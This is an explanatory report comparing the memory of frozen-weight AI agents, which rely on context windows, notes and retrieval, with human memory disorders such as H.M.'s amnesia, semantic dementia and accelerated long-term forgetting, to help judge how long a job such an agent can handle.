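# What human memory research says about agents that learn only through context and retrieval

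## Human memory, agent memory and the question to be judged

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and looking things up. In most commercial agents today, the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input) stay fixed after release. Such a frozen-weight agent carries its experience forward as text, partly in the context window, which is the text the model can read at once, and partly in notes and files that the agent can search later. People who build and study these agents often compare them to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep most of their older knowledge but can no longer form lasting memories of new events and facts. If the comparison holds, it should influence how long a job people give such an agent.

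Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its billing software for six months. The software calculates what each customer owes after tax and discounts, sends the invoices and retries failed card payments. The engineers who maintained it until now fixed bugs, kept up with changes in the tax rules and got the system through each month-end. They also knew many things nobody had written down, such as which old customer has a contract with odd rounding, which log warning is harmless and whom to ask in finance before touching a refund. A manager must judge beforehand whether an agent with frozen weights can do this job. Misjudging it means either sending wrong invoices or paying engineers for six months of work the agent could have done.

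### One cycle of the agent's work

The model at the centre of an agent only continues a text. A surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else.

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, the agent's progress file, the complaint, some of the code.
2. The model's output names an action, such as a search of the payment log. The harness carries it out and appends the result to the context, and the model reads the longer text and names the next action. After some dozens of rounds the cause turns up. The payment provider sometimes confirms a charge late, and the billing software, having received nothing, charges the card again.
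3. The agent corrects the code and writes a note to its external store, meaning the notes, logs, code and databases that it can write to and later search: "Provider may confirm late. Check for a pending charge before retrying."
4. The session ends and its context goes with it, or the context fills up while there is still work to do. In the second case the harness compacts: it pauses the agent, has a model summarise the context and puts the much shorter summary in its place. A detail that the summary leaves out survives only if it is also in the store.
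5. Two months later another customer reports a double charge. The agent searches the store, and the harness places the entries that best match the query in the context. This is retrieval. If the search misses the note, the investigation starts from scratch.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes one such arrangement for programming work, and a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference in Europe walks through the files it uses. The first session turns a vague request, such as one for a clone of the chat program Slack, into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, a start-up script and a repository that keeps past versions of the code. Later sessions begin by reading the progress file. The team keeps the feature list in a strict data format because its models were less likely to overwrite that than ordinary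 formatted text, though the format doesn't prevent them from doing so. Anthropic compares the set-up to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

A bigger context window postpones the problem. *Long-running Agents*, a 2026 overview, notes that even a million-token window fills up (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that the quality of a model's work starts to fall well before the limit. Six months of complaints, logs and code changes would fill such a window many times over.

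*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) describes the model as drawing its output X from a probability distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and C is the context. Changing what the agent does therefore requires changing θ or C. Notes, retrieval and compaction change only C, so after any number of sessions t the weights are still the original ones, θ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub>. Xu and colleagues accept that an agent with its notes may be far better in month six than in week one, but without the notes it would be no more competent than when it started.

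| Part of the agent | What changes it | How long the change lasts | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Everything the agent reads or writes | Until compaction or the end of the session | The complaint, the log lines, the reasoning so far |
| External store | New notes, edits to code, database entries | Until someone overwrites or deletes it | The note on late confirmations, the corrected code |
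| Weights | Training before release | Fixed for the six months | Programming, English, what an invoice is |

The company might switch to a newer model halfway through. Three months of work on this software would normally not have shaped the new model's weights, so the switch would not count as weight-level learning. That term means a lasting change to the weights, or to small add-on weights (adapters), caused by experience after deployment. A new model can also be a poor fit for the existing harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers built context resets into the harness. The post uses this fix, which they later tried with Claude Opus 4.5, as an example of how assumptions about a model's limits become outdated.

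### Kinds of memory in people

Sridhar, Khamaj and Asthana (2023), in *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory*, divide human memory into three main types. Working memory is a small, short-lived store for whatever a person is thinking about, such as the running total while adding up a restaurant bill. Declarative memory holds what a person can consciously recall. It consists of episodic memory for particular events (who sat opposite at dinner last night) and semantic memory for general knowledge (that restaurants expect payment before one leaves). Non-declarative memory covers learning that needs no conscious recollection, and includes procedural memory for skills and habits. The textbook chapter *Memory Systems* gives the example of an experienced musician who plays a simple scale without conscious thought.

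Two brain structures matter most for the comparison with agents. The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the head, is necessary for storing new events quickly, such as where a driver parked today. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns more slowly and holds general knowledge, such as what a car park is and how to pay there. Consolidation is the process by which new memories become stable and the brain partly rebuilds them in the neocortex as lasting knowledge. Someone who has just moved to a town finds the station by recalling yesterday's walk. A year later, they know the way without recalling a particular walk, and most of their memories of the separate walks have faded.

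The details are in dispute. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a 2026 review, describes a gradual shift from dependence on the hippocampus to dependence on the neocortex, in which memories change in character as well as location. *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* re-examines the premises of the standard account one by one.

### The patient H.M.

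Much of this picture comes from studies of Henry Molaison, known in the medical literature as H.M. He had his first minor epileptic seizures at the age of ten, and by his twenties major ones had made it impossible for him to work. Drugs did not control them. On September 1, 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, hoping to make the seizures less severe. He took out most of the amygdala, the front part of the hippocampus behind it, and nearly all of the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, through which the hippocampus gets much of its input.

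The removal extended less far back from the tips of the lobes than the 8 centimetres Scoville thought. After Molaison's death in 2008, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues photographed his brain in 2,401 slices and found about 2 cubic centimetres of hippocampus left on each side, with apparently healthy cells (*Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain*, 2014). Researchers who had scanned his brain in the 1990s doubted that this remnant could do much, since the operation had cut it off from its inputs. Some popular accounts are therefore wrong to say that H.M. had no hippocampus, though the loss of function was severe.

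Molaison's seizures became less disabling, but he also suffered a loss of recent memory that nobody had expected. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes how this affected his daily life. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even though he might have used it the day before. He reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. Half an hour after lunch, he could not name anything he had eaten, or remember that he had eaten at all. Ten months after the family moved a few blocks along the same street, he still had not learned the new address, though he knew the old one perfectly. When Brenda Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27.

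His IQ was 112, against 104 before the operation, but his memory quotient was 67 on a scale where 100 is average. His reasoning, language and personality were intact. So was his working memory. Patients with this degree of amnesia could remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them, but forgot it as soon as their attention shifted. He had lost some memories from the three years before the surgery, while older ones seemed normal to Scoville and Milner. But Annese and colleagues later reported that he kept his general knowledge of people and places from before 1953 and could not relive particular episodes. He also later learned some new motor skills, though he didn't remember practising them.

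Scoville and Milner remark that a casual observer would have taken Molaison for a fairly normal man. To find the deficit, an observer had to come back after an interruption. A manager who watches the agent fix one bug in one afternoon has likewise not seen enough to judge its memory.

### The comparison as its proponents make it

The comparison appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Boaz Barak (2023), in *Memento and Large Language Models*, likened the model to Molaison and to the hero of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes, Polaroid photographs and tattoos. Barak asked ChatGPT for a poem about the 2022 World Cup final, which took place after its training data ended, and got verses that would have fitted any final. When he pasted in a summary of the match as a "memento", the poem named Messi, Mbappé and the winner.

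Barak also asked whether reasoning of this kind could be enough for a computation of any length. In theory it can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one cell of its tape at a time and follows a fixed table of rules, yet it can carry out any computation that a larger machine can. Errors make this harder, but computer scientists have methods for coping with many kinds of error. So a small window and a fixed set of rules are no barrier in principle. But the machine's designer supplied the right rules at the start, and the machine always finds its place on the tape. The theorem does not establish whether a given set of frozen weights is good enough for this billing software, or whether the agent will find the right note in month five.

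By 2025 the comparison to amnesia had become common. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) collects remarks in which Karpathy, an AI researcher, compares language models to a coworker with anterograde amnesia, who does not build up expertise once training is over. In his view, a lot of human learning feels like writing oneself an explicit reminder ("with this kind of problem, try that"), and models could do the same by editing their own standing instructions. He did not conclude that the weights must change, and he left open, among other details, how such knowledge might later pass from text into habit.

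*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses the analogy to identify what language models lack. Citing Scoville and Milner, it argues that a model has its immediate context and the distant past before its training ended, but nothing in between, because what it reads in context never reaches the weights that store long-term knowledge. The paper calls the missing step consolidation and proposes new model designs to supply it. Xu and colleagues draw a similar distinction by comparing a lesson written in a diary, which helps only someone who opens the diary at the right moment, with a lesson a person has absorbed, which is available everywhere.

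Others expect better notes to help agents a great deal. The essay *When Memories Get Good* attributes the failures of early memory features largely to a lack of skill. It is hard for a model to write a useful note because it has to guess how a future copy of itself will react, but training has already improved how models use their notes. Developers have also borrowed terms from the brain to describe work on these notes. Anthropic uses the word "dreaming" for a process that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. MemGPT was an early system for managing an agent's context, and its developers proposed a "sleep-time" process that, as Xu and colleagues observe, rewrites text but does not change the model's weights. A manager who reads that an agent "consolidates its memories" therefore still has to ask whether its notes or its weights change.

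### Three questions for the manager

Molaison had one of several memory disorders, and an agent with an excellent notebook and vast general knowledge may more closely resemble a patient with a different disorder, or no patient at all. To judge whether the comparison is right, we need to compare the agent's strengths and gaps with those of different disorders. We then need to examine what people with amnesia can still learn, and how far notes and reminders make up for what they can't learn, in both people and agents.

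Even a perfect analogy between human and agent memory would not show which competences depend on weight-level learning, so it could not tell the manager whether closing the books at month-end does. This report starts with why brains consolidate memories, then turns to experiments on how models generalise from examples in context and from training on the same examples. It then sorts long jobs by what they demand. After that, it covers tests that can distinguish an agent with more stored notes from one whose weights have changed, and the drawbacks of changing the weights. One drawback is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material alone.

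The last steps are to work out how far the answers to the other two questions should change forecasts of agents' autonomy, and what evidence would settle the points that remain open. Forecasters often express an agent's autonomy as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which they predict the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. Six months of billing work is a long task by that measure, but a human engineer who spent that long in one place would also be much better at the job by the end.

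## Which memory disorder an agent most resembles

Henry Molaison forgot his lunch within half an hour, but an agent that writes "had soup" to its external store will still have the entry six months later. The agent's difficulty is finding the entry again, and even a thousand such entries would not change its weights. Because these problems differ from Molaison's, another memory disorder may fit agents better than his, despite the popular comparison. One way to check is to match each part of an agent with a part of the brain, then look for the disorder that damages the corresponding parts.

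### Matching the parts

The hippocampus and the neocortex differ in what they store as well as in speed. *Vocabulary relearning in semantic dementia* (Hoffman, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) describes a popular theory in which the hippocampus keeps individual experiences distinct, while the neocortex keeps what many experiences have in common and discards the details. Because neocortical knowledge isn't tied to any one occasion, people can apply it to new cases.

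| Part of the agent | Closest match in the brain | Writing speed and capacity | Durability | Effect on later processing | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Neocortex | Slow, and only in training; very large | Fixed for as long as the company uses the model | Affect every output | The neocortex goes on learning |
| Context window | Working memory | Immediate; up to a million tokens or so | Until compaction or the end of the session | Strong while the text is there, none afterwards | The window is vastly larger and holds text word for word |
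| External store | Hippocampus | Immediate; practically unlimited | Until someone overwrites or deletes the entry | None until retrieval | Hippocampal memories fade, but they also feed the neocortex |
| Retrieval | Recall from a cue | Stores nothing; returns a few entries per search | As long as the entries stay in the context | Determines which entries can matter | Memories can come back unasked, whereas a search has to be run |

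The context window only loosely matches human short-term memory. Healthy adults could repeat about seven digits in order in the norms that Hoffman and colleagues used, while a large window can hold the text of several books. A window can also contain the full record of a session that lasted hours, whereas a person would rely on the hippocampus to remember a session that long.

The external store is fast and specific, like the hippocampus, but a note in it has no effect until a search puts it in the context. An engineer who dealt with a double charge in March may feel uneasy in May on seeing a similar gap in the payment log, without trying to recall anything. The agent can't use its note about late confirmations unless the harness searches automatically or the agent suspects that there is something to look for and searches.

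In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, Suri and Manocha (2026) describe current memory systems for agents as having "a sophisticated hippocampus and no neocortex". The rest of their argument makes clear that they mean these agents lack neocortical learning, which would store recent experience in the model's weights. The phrase is wrong if taken literally, because a language model has something like an enormous neocortex, full of what it learned before release.

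They also tested what such a route would add, using a system that turns past conversations into an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, and combines it with ordinary retrieval. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 41% correctly with retrieval alone, 22% with the adapter alone and 52% with both. Part of the gain came from questions where retrieval had missed the evidence, but the adapter still added 4 to 5 points when the model received exactly the right passages. On a second benchmark, the same model gained less than 2 points over retrieval alone, which could easily be chance.

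So the missing route probably makes memory somewhat worse, at least in small models, though the adapter alone did much worse than the other half alone. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model remembers what someone told it, so they provide little evidence about whether it gets better at finding billing bugs.

### Anterograde amnesia damages the other half

In anterograde amnesia, the fast store fails but some slow learning survives. Molaison learned new motor skills, and *New semantic learning in patients with large medial temporal lobe lesions* describes two patients who learned some new facts, though far fewer than healthy people. A frozen-weight agent has nearly the opposite pattern, with a fast store that works better than a human hippocampus and no slow learning.

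Comparing an agent to a person with anterograde amnesia seems natural because neither remembers the previous day and both depend on what somebody wrote down. This outward similarity may be enough for questions about interruptions, handovers and notebooks. But it is a poor guide to what an agent can do with the material it finds. For that, a better comparison is with patients who can store new events but can't turn them into general knowledge.

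### Semantic dementia

Semantic dementia comes close to this. It is a progressive disease that shrinks the front of the temporal lobes and erodes general knowledge of words, objects and people. As the disease progresses, a patient shown a picture of a swan may call it a duck, then a bird, then an animal. Hoffman and colleagues stress that patients have more trouble knowing what the thing is than finding the word for it. One patient, asked whether she had a good appetite, replied that she had forgotten what appetite was.

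Memory for recent events holds up much better. The three patients in Hoffman and colleagues' study knew the date and their location when they were first diagnosed, and one often travelled alone to the university for her appointments. According to the treatment review *Semantic Variant Primary Progressive Aphasia*, the brain areas that support episodic memory, including the rear of the hippocampus, are usually reasonably preserved. These patients should therefore depend unusually heavily on the fast store when they relearn lost words, so the results are relevant to anyone who relies on an agent's notes.

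*Relearning and retention of verbal labels in a case of semantic dementia* (Heredia, Sage and colleagues, 2009) reviews early attempts to reteach words to people with the condition. One of them, D.M., a 59-year-old surgeon, was already practising the words he was losing for several hours a day. Researchers gave him 100 words from four categories to read aloud for half an hour daily. After two weeks he could list many more members of each category, but he recited them in almost exactly the order on the sheet and added none that weren't on it. He also improved on makes of car, which the researchers had not trained, but he had been studying those in a book. After eight weeks without practice, he was back to his starting level.

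Another patient, C.R., relearned the names of 20 objects she no longer recognised. She practised for 20 minutes a day for three weeks, with reminders of where such things occurred in her own life (the duck on her wall, the ducks in the pond). She named all 20 at the end of training and again 60 days later. When the testers showed her the same pictures in a different order and on a different background colour, her score fell to 15. Six months after training, she named 13 in the original format and 8 in the altered one.

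### Does varied practice help?

Hoffman and colleagues tried to reduce this rigidity in two experiments. For the first, they chose 75 pictures that each patient could not name. The patient practised 25 of them in the same order every day and 25 in an order that changed daily, and didn't practise the other 25. Training took about 20 minutes each weekday for three weeks, mostly by telephone. The follow-up tests used new orders.

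Two of the patients, M.B. and J.W., could name almost everything by the third week. Over the next seven months, both remembered more of the words they had practised in varying orders, although for J.W. the difference could have been chance. Practice did not help with the other words. M.B. named none of them in 100 attempts, and J.W. named one. The third patient, M.T., who had the most severe impairment, learned about a quarter of the names and had forgotten them all a week later.

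The second experiment, with M.B. and J.W. only, varied the pictures. For 25 objects, the patients practised with three different photographs, and for another 25, they saw one photograph three times. The tests included a new photograph of each object and a lookalike with a different name. In an earlier study of this kind, the trained object was an old stove-top kettle, the new example was an electric kettle and the lookalike was a teapot.

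Both patients named more of the new examples after practising with three photographs. J.W. named about 90% of the new examples, misnamed only about 10% of the lookalikes, and still knew all 50 trained words seven months later. But varied practice also made M.B. more likely to give the trained name to the wrong object. Across the two kinds of training, she came to misname five lookalikes that she had named correctly before the study.

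The benefit has two possible explanations. The three photographs may have left three separate records in the hippocampus, so that a new picture was more likely to resemble one of them. An agent with three notes on late payments instead of one would improve in the same way, without understanding late payments any better. Alternatively, the variety may have forced the patients to use what remained of their general knowledge. Hoffman and colleagues lean towards this second explanation, partly because patients who still know more about an object tend to relearn its name better.

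Mayberry, Sage and colleagues (2011), in *Relearning in semantic dementia reflects contributions…*, give another reason to favour it. Their patients failed to apply relearned names to some of the right objects, and also applied them to some closely related wrong ones. A learner who stored only separate, specific records should make the first mistake but rarely the second, so the damaged neocortex was apparently still contributing to the relearning, though poorly.

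### The patients who did generalise

C.U.B., a 53-year-old former civil servant in Spain, is the best-known exception. Heredia and colleagues had her practise 28 words every day for a month and left another 28 untrained for comparison. She practised in a fixed order, which should have encouraged rote learning, but the tests mixed up the order and added the untrained pictures.

| Test | Trained words named | Untrained words named |
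|---|---|---|
| Just before training | 2 of 28 | 6 of 28 |
| Just after training | 28 of 28 | 5 of 28 |
| One month later | 27 of 28 | 6 of 28 |
| Six months later | 23 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

She also named 155 of 168 new pictures of the trained objects. Her errors were mainly on atypical pictures, such as a banana cut into pieces, so she may have been going by appearance. It is harder to explain how long the words lasted, given that her score on a test of general knowledge fell from 33 to 18 out of 52, which is no better than guessing. Heredia and colleagues suspect that she retained the words by using them at home, but they admit that this doesn't explain all her errors. At six months she had lost "cow" and called a picture of one a dromedary, another word from the training set.

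The content of the training may matter too. *Successful short-term re-learning and generalisation of concepts in semantic dementia* (Suárez-González, Savage and Caine, 2016) compared ordinary naming practice with training that enriched the concept behind each word. The patient, a 62-year-old woman, learned names by both methods. The words taught with the enriched training carried over better to new situations, and only they were still above their starting level six weeks after practice stopped. If something similar holds for agents, a note that explains why the payment provider confirms late should be more useful than one that only gives the fix. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

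In most of this research, how much patients still know seems to matter for how much they can learn. In *The Dynamic Interplay between Loss of Semantic Memory and Semantic Learning Capacity*, Luzzi, Baldinelli and colleagues (2023) taught 12 patients and 6 healthy people invented names for 20 abstract figures. Patients with mild disease recalled fewer names than the healthy group, and patients with moderate disease recalled fewer still. The names were new to everyone, so the patients weren't just relearning half-lost words. Patients with less general knowledge tended to learn less new material.

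But C.U.B. doesn't fit this pattern well, and neither do the three patients in *Rehabilitation in semantic dementia* (Senaha, Brucki and Nitrini, 2010). The patient with the lowest initial naming score went from naming none of his 65 trained words to naming all of them in six months, while his score on a standard naming test, which the training did not target, fell from 11.6% to 8.3%.

All these studies are small, and many of the patients were unusually determined. J.W. drew the training pictures from memory in her spare time. The patient in *Relearning and Retaining Personally-Relevant Words using Computer-Based Flashcard Software* made her own cards for 20 months and retained 139 of 591 words well. It is also unclear how much misapplied names harm daily life, since Savage, Lampe and Nickels, in *No negative impact of word retraining on vocabulary use*, found no such damage to patients'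 communication after tailored training. Still, the broad pattern has held over three decades of this work, which Shebani and Patterson (2024) review in *(What) can patients with semantic dementia learn?* They conclude that relearning often succeeds with long practice, tends to fade when practice stops and often fails to carry over to other examples of the same thing.

### Accelerated long-term forgetting

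Some people learn normally and pass a memory test half an hour later, but lose much of the material within days. This is called accelerated long-term forgetting. Researchers have studied it most closely in transient epileptic amnesia, a form of epilepsy that typically begins around age 60. The seizures are short spells of amnesia, often on waking. Drugs stop the seizures in more than 90% of patients, but the accelerated forgetting can continue.

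Baker, Savage and colleagues (2021), in *The syndrome of transient epileptic amnesia*, read a list of 15 words to 19 patients and 22 healthy people, repeating it until each could recall at least 12. The two groups needed about the same number of repetitions and forgot at about the same rate between 40 seconds and 30 minutes, but a week later the patients had lost significantly more. Baker and colleagues had excluded anyone who did badly on ordinary memory tests, so those tests could not detect this deficit. They report that doctors still tell worried patients that their memory is normal.

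The loss can begin the same day. Hoefeijzers, Dewar and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerated Long-Term Forgetting Can Become Apparent Within 3–8 Hours of Wakefulness*, taught four word lists to 11 patients known to forget too fast and 16 healthy people. They tested a different list after 30 minutes, 3 hours, 8 hours and 24 hours, because repeated tests of one list could refresh it and hide the forgetting. The groups did not differ significantly at 30 minutes. By 8 hours the patients were clearly worse, and the first night's sleep brought no further loss.

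An agent can produce a similar curve. In the agent's first week on the billing software, its store holds 20 notes, and almost any search finds the right one. By month four the store may hold 3,000, including dozens about late payments, some of them out of date. The agent could then miss a note that it used perfectly on the day it wrote it. A one-day trial will not reveal this, just as the 30-minute test did not reveal the patients' problem.

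The causes differ, however. After a week, Hoefeijzers and colleagues' patients were also worse at recognising the words, so their trouble wasn't only in finding memories that were still intact. With an agent, someone can check the store. If the note is there and the agent does the job once the note is in its context, the search failed. If there is no note, the agent never wrote one, or compaction or a later edit removed the information.

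It is not yet known why the patients forget. One explanation is that the first stages of consolidation fail. Atherton, Filippini and colleagues (2019) propose in *Encoding-related brain activity and accelerated forgetting in transient epileptic amnesia* that the memories are faulty from the start and that later, similar experiences interfere with them. When they scanned 15 patients looking at photographs, they found weaker hippocampal activity for the pictures the patients later forgot. Healthy people showed no such difference. Mameniškienė, Puteikis and colleagues (2020) reviewed 51 group studies in *A Review of Accelerated Long-Term Forgetting in Epilepsy* and found contradictory evidence on how the forgetting relates to seizures, sleep and medication.

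Atherton and colleagues' idea has a close parallel in agents. A note like "Fixed the payment bug" is useful while the rest of the session is still in context, but after forty payment bugs, the agent can't tell from the note which one it refers to.

### Where an agent differs from every patient

The dementia research is hard to apply to agents mainly because a model's general knowledge is intact and very large. A patient may be unable to tell whether an electric kettle counts as a kettle. A model given the note about late confirmations already has extensive knowledge of payment systems, and might well infer that refunds could go wrong in the same way. The rigidity of D.M. and C.R. is therefore not evidence that agents will be equally rigid.

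The comparison with patients suggests where agents might fail. If specific records are only as useful as the general knowledge a learner brings to them, notes should work best where a company's software resembles thousands of other systems and worst where it is unusual, as with an old customer whose contract has odd rounding rules. An agent might fail to apply a note about that contract to a new kind of invoice, or might start rounding other customers' bills the same way. Patients make similar mistakes, but only experiments on models can show how often agents make them.

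An agent is also worse off than a patient in one way. Mayberry and colleagues' results suggest that even a damaged neocortex learns a little from practice, whereas an agent's frozen weights don't change over six months of work. The clinical studies can't show whether this disadvantage matters more in a long job than the model's head start in knowledge.

An agent can also reread its store word for word. C.R.'s recall fell from 20 names to 13 in six months, but a text file keeps its contents, so an agent doesn't need the daily drill that took up so much of the patients' time. Rereading doesn't help when the file is wrong or when nobody managed to put the lesson into words.

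An agent can be copied. A company could give one billing agent's notes, including any mistakes, to 50 others in a minute. Copying also lets researchers run the same agent on the same task with and without its notes, an experiment that is impossible with patients.

None of the three disorders matches an agent's combination of intact general knowledge, an exact record of events and no slow learning, so the best comparison depends on the manager's question. Anterograde amnesia is the most useful for questions about working from notes after every interruption. Semantic dementia is more informative about whether a lesson stored as a specific record will carry over to a new case, as long as the manager allows for the model's much greater knowledge. Accelerated forgetting is mainly relevant to when to test. It suggests testing the agent again after several weeks of other work, on something it has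 had no reason to look up in the meantime.

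## What people with amnesia can and cannot learn

In 1962 Brenda Milner reported that Henry Molaison had improved at a task he didn't remember doing. He had to draw a line between two star-shaped outlines while he could see his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. He got faster and made fewer errors within each session and over three days of practice, though the sessions never felt familiar to him. Milner reported no control group, but later studies of motor learning compared Molaison with healthy volunteers. He started out worse than they did but improved steadily. He kept the mirror-drawing skill for almost a year.

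Practice of this kind lastingly changes how the brain responds, so it is the closest human counterpart to weight-level learning. Patients like Molaison can learn this way with almost no memory of the practice, but how much they can learn depends heavily on what is being learned.

### Skills and habits

People with amnesia can also learn to read mirrored text. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1980 experiment in which Neal Cohen and Larry Squire taught this skill to eight people with amnesia and six without. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually in heavy drinkers. It damages different parts of the brain from those Molaison lost.

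Patients with amnesia and controls read cards with three mirror-reversed nouns on three consecutive days, and again 13 weeks later. Half the cards were repeated and the other half were always new. Both groups became faster on both kinds of card, so their skill at reading mirrored text extended to words they had not practised. Both still had the skill after 13 weeks. But the patients benefited less than the controls from seeing the same words again, and they had trouble recognising which words they had read.

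Other skills transfer less well. One Korsakoff patient learned a procedure for squaring two-digit numbers and applied it at the same rate as healthy people, but he couldn't explain it or handle exceptions to it. Four others got better at identifying a set of incomplete pictures but showed no benefit on a new set of similar difficulty. Oudman and colleagues caution that many of these studies were very small or had no controls.

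Habits can also form without awareness. A patient known as E.P. had no detectable memory for events after encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, destroyed much of his medial temporal lobes. Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire trained him for many weeks to pick the correct object from each of eight pairs. He became good at it, but could not describe the task at the start of each session. When the researchers changed the format of the test, his performance fell sharply. An earlier study had found that Molaison and another severely amnesic patient could not learn this kind of task at all, so the ability is either fragile or very slow to appear.

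### Facts

Facts are much harder to learn. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes how John Gabrieli and colleagues tried to teach Molaison the meanings of eight rare words, including "quotidian", "manumit" and "hegira". Molaison read each word aloud with its definition, and the tests didn't require him to remember having seen it before. Healthy people learned the words in 7.3 trials on average and could then use them in new sentences. Molaison had learned none of them when the researchers stopped after 20 trials. They estimated that he would have needed 335, about 46 times as many as the controls, but nobody tested whether he would eventually have learned them.

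Another experiment used 40 unusual three-word sentences, such as "MEDICINE cured HICCUP". A group of patients with amnesia went from completing none of them to completing 19%, while controls completed more than 75%. E.P., one of the patients, learned nothing.

Molaison repeated some everyday experiences far more than 335 times. In 1958 he moved with his parents to a small house near Hartford, Connecticut. After walking through its rooms thousands of times, he could draw an accurate floor plan of it in 1966 and again in 1977, three years after he moved out.

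He had also learned something about people who became famous after his operation. O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004), in *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia*, tested this in 2002, when he was 76. On the first day they read him first names and asked for whatever last name came to mind. He gave the famous last name for 12 of 35 people who had become famous since 1953. The next day they described each person before giving the first name, and his score rose to 23. For people famous before 1953, it rose from 18 to 33 of 35. Since the descriptions helped, he must have known something about the people who became famous after 1953 beyond the sound of their names.

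O'Kane and colleagues then showed Molaison and 11 controls pairs of names, each with one famous name and one from the Boston telephone book. For the more recent celebrities, he chose correctly about 88% of the time, against 94% for the controls, which was not a significant difference. A multiple-choice test alone would therefore have made his knowledge look nearly normal, but when asked why the people he had recognised were famous, he gave only half as many facts as the controls, 0.76 per person against 1.54. His better answers included that John Glenn was "the first rocketeer" and that Lee Harvey Oswald had assassinated the president.

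The choice of test mattered for other patients too. The two people in *New semantic learning in patients with large medial temporal lobe lesions* had shown no knowledge of recent facts and faces in conventional tests, but they showed some when they could rely on a feeling of familiarity, for example when picking a famous face from among unknown ones. Davis and Gaskell (2009), in *A complementary systems account of word learning*, take this as a sign that the neocortex learns a little from each exposure to a fact, even without help from the hippocampus. On their account, the neocortex learns both facts and skills directly, but retains little of them unless they recur very often.

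### Jon, who grew up with amnesia

Jon lost much of his hippocampus on both sides because of a lack of oxygen soon after birth. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe one of his visits to their London laboratory. The lift at the underground station was out of order, so he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift, and when they asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He knew how he normally left the station but didn't remember climbing the steps.

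People with developmental amnesia forget messages, lose their belongings and get lost in new places, but they learn to talk and read at the usual ages. In the largest group studied, 18 patients had an average IQ of 95. Their average memory score was 61, compared with 108 for matched controls. They did very well on tests of vocabulary and of which things go together. Jon's general knowledge was slightly better than that of eight university students.

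Jon's learning looks much less normal in the laboratory. When researchers taught him and a control group new facts, the controls could reliably recall them after three trials, while Jon could recall only half after six. He sometimes got a fact right on one trial and wrong on the next. Twelve weeks after the first session, he recalled 17% of the facts from that session and 33% of those from the second, while the controls recalled 20% and 41%. The gap had narrowed because the controls had forgotten most of what they had learned.

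How patients practise also makes a large difference. Three patients, including Jon, studied a text and answered questions from memory after each reading, but their recall levelled off at about 35% of the material. In another experiment, four patients watched videos based on the same texts and practised with multiple-choice questions. They later answered 85% of the questions without the choices, though they still struggled when simply asked to say what they remembered. Elward, Rugg and Vargha-Khadem (2021), in *When the brain, but not the person, remembers*, report a similar gap for word pairs. Five patients recognised the right partner for a word 78% of the time but could produce it only 10% of the time.

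### Does this learning bypass the hippocampus?

Elward and Vargha-Khadem conclude from Jon's case that a working hippocampus isn't crucial for acquiring general knowledge when the damage comes very early, because he built up his knowledge after the injury. The neighbouring cortex can learn what many experiences have in common, and a young brain may reorganise itself to make better use of that cortex. People injured as adults do worse. P.S., who was injured at 40, kept her old vocabulary but did poorly on words and celebrities that had appeared since.

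Duff and colleagues think that researchers have gradually changed the question. Researchers originally asked whether learning facts depends on the hippocampus, as learning events does. After Molaison and E.P. scored zero, researchers began to count any score above zero as evidence that learning facts doesn't depend on it. But the hippocampus could be necessary for learning facts normally even if people can learn some facts without it. Duff and colleagues find no replicated case in which someone with hippocampal damage learned new facts both at a normal speed and in normal amounts, when the facts included arbitrary connections such as the link between a new word and its meaning.

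They apply this standard to K.C., a Toronto man whose brain injury left him unable to recall any event from his life. He slowly learned new facts in experiments by Endel Tulving's group, who in 1991 described such learning as "partially or perhaps even wholly preserved". Duff and colleagues object that those experiments had no control group. They also argue that the comparison between Jon's two kinds of memory is uneven, because his knowledge came from repeated exposure over many years, while he saw the events only once, in a testing session.

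People with amnesia can learn new labels when the labels draw on what they already know. In one experiment, four adults with hippocampal amnesia repeatedly described abstract shapes to a partner, who had to put matching cards in the right order. The patients came up with labels such as "siesta man" for a figure that looked like someone lying against a tree. Over the trials they needed less time and fewer words, and they improved as fast as healthy people. They learned little when their partners chose the labels, because those labels were arbitrary to them.

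Despite their different conclusions, both sides accept that amnesia makes rapid fact learning much worse and that some slow learning survives. Molaison is good evidence that slow learning survives, because what was left of his hippocampus probably did little. Duff and colleagues argue more convincingly that, in adults, this learning falls well short of normal. Jon's case is harder to interpret because he still has some hippocampal tissue and nobody knows how much it contributes.

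### Learning computer commands with vanishing cues

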